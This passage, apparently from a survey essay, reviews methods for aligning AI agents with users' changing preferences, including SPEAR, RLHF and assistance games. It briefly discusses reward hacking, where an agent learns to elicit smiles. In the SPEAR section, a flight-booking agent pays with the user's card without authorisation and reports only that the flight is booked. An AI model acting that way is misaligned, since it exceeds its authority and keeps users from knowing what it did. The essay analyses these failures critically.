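$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i \, \hat{\zeta} \left(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\right) - \tau_i$$

The reaction ζ̂ is negative when the user is displeased, α sets the size of the adjustment, and τ is a threshold. Suppose Alice frowns at a dinner that scored 3 for enjoyment when her ideal is 8. With ζ̂ = −1, α = 0.1 and τ = 0, the weight on enjoyment rises by 0.5. If the dinner also scored 9 for health when her ideal is 7, the weight on health falls by 0.2. The threshold doesn't work well as printed, because with τ = 0.1 a completely neutral reaction would still lower every weight by 0.1.

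The weights can therefore start out unknown, but this version of the method needs an ideal level for every objective, and Harland and colleagues don't explain where those levels come from. They also suggest training the agent to interpret reactions by reward, which would avoid the ideal levels but might teach it to produce smiles. They acknowledge that their method could make such reward hacking worse and harder to notice.

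The method assumes even more firmly that its list of objectives is complete. If Alice frowns because dinner was too expensive, and price isn't on the list, the assistant will attribute the frown to health or enjoyment and switch to another policy that doesn't help. Harland and colleagues hope that the review process will reveal missing objectives, but someone would then have to add them and train new policies.

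The agent is also designed to change its policy only after something has gone wrong. Harland and colleagues consider some misalignment inevitable, because no system can know a new user's preferences perfectly, and they recommend explanations and repair afterwards. That is acceptable if the user merely dislikes a dinner, but not if the dinner contains peanuts and the user is allergic to them.

Any fixed set of weights also produces a winner, even if Alice has no settled view. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* suggests giving an agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it decide only if the same option scores highest on all of them. In the table, mostly salads scores highest when health is weighted at 65%, and the mixture does at 55%. If both weightings are reasonable for Alice, the assistant should treat the choice as hard and leave it to her. Making the salads slightly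 better in both respects would break a tie but wouldn't settle a hard choice, which is how the paper distinguishes the two. The paper doesn't test the idea, and someone still has to decide which weightings count as reasonable.

### Working out the preference together

Of these proposals, SPEAR (Long and Chilton, 2026) builds the least into the agent in advance. The name stands for specification, process, evaluation, adaptation and recalibration, which Long and Chilton explain using the example of an agent that books flights.

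A user in New York asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. To make the request specific, the agent suggests interpreting it as a flight from LaGuardia for under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and asks whether that would be suitable. She replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100. She may not have had this rule until she saw the suggestion.

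Process concerns when the agent should act and when it should ask. In one example, an agent booking a flight finds that the company's payment account has expired, so it charges the user's own card and reports only that the flight is booked. It has completed the task, but the user had not authorized it to choose how to pay. For evaluation, the agent should give her the facts she needs to judge the result, such as that the flight costs $350 but lands half an hour later than she asked.

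Adaptation and recalibration concern later trips. If the agent saves the $100 rule and she keeps accepting it, the rule may become a habit even after a shorter journey to the airport matters more to her. She may agree once to use her own card as a workaround, then end up regularly lending her employer money. Long and Chilton point out that repeated acceptance doesn't show that a default is still appropriate. They want agents to ask whether to keep such rules and to let people edit them. The way she uses the agent may also change. After several good bookings, she may read only the summary, or assume that the agent remembers a preference it never saved.

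SPEAR replaces a given preference with an understanding that the user and the agent build and repair together. It assumes the user will notice when a suggestion is wrong and know how to correct it. The interviews about selling a camera give this assumption some support, since people who couldn't foresee a situation often had a clear view once they saw it. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, corrections also helped agents recover after a simulated user's preferences changed, but the simulated users always knew what they wanted.

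But the agent's suggestion can influence her. If the agent had first suggested a limit of $600, she might have thought $500 was a bargain. She and the agent would then understand each other, but the agent would have partly created the preference. Long and Chilton define alignment in terms of "appropriate agency" and "calibrated reliance". Comparing reliance with the agent's performance can show whether the reliance is calibrated, but the definition gives no test for whether agency is appropriate.

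### The case for keeping preferences

Alignment work still usually relies on preferences. A 2026 review, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The review treats this as a fault, but there are practical reasons to use preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers use them where there is no right answer to check, such as when judging which of two poems is better. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* adds that data on people's choices are abundant, and that the alternatives tend to rely on experts, which makes them less democratic.

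Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, defends RLHF on philosophical grounds. People can often tell that one arrangement is less unjust than another without agreeing on what perfect justice would be, and RLHF similarly improves a model through comparisons and repairs. In a 2026 article, Pattison argues that RLHF's lack of fixed principles and its constant updating are therefore strengths. This is a good answer to the demand for a complete theory of value first. It is less convincing about influence, because a person making a series of comparisons can approve every step of a change that they would have rejected at the start.

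Assistance games provide a stronger defence. The agent always treats the person's preference as unknown, and it has no incentive to deceive her because its score depends on her true reward, not her feedback. *AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that the approach can work in a fairly complex setting, where an assistant helps someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told what the structure is.

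*The Specification Trap* (2025) replies that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. Benavoli and colleagues try to address part of this problem by allowing for a person who can't rank two options. They criticise the usual practice of forcing a choice, because it can make a rational person look erratic. A rating form could include the option "I can't compare these". *AI Agents and Hard Choices* doubts that this would work on a large scale, because few people can reliably tell being unable to compare options from being indifferent or uncertain.

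Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the most precise result on changing preferences in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the person knows her current preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her preference can change every round. Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall averages 0.1 points per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over 100 million. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe to be true.

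The guarantee holds only if Alice cooperates and follows a learning algorithm of her own, and the assistant sees the true reward after every round. All of her preferences must also be fixed in sequence before the first round, so that nothing the assistant does can affect them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if Alice's preferences may depend on earlier rounds. If a question on Monday makes her want a burger on Tuesday, the guarantee no longer applies. A limit on influence like the one Kanwal and Tran propose might keep such effects small, but the theorem covers only preferences that the assistant doesn't affect at all.
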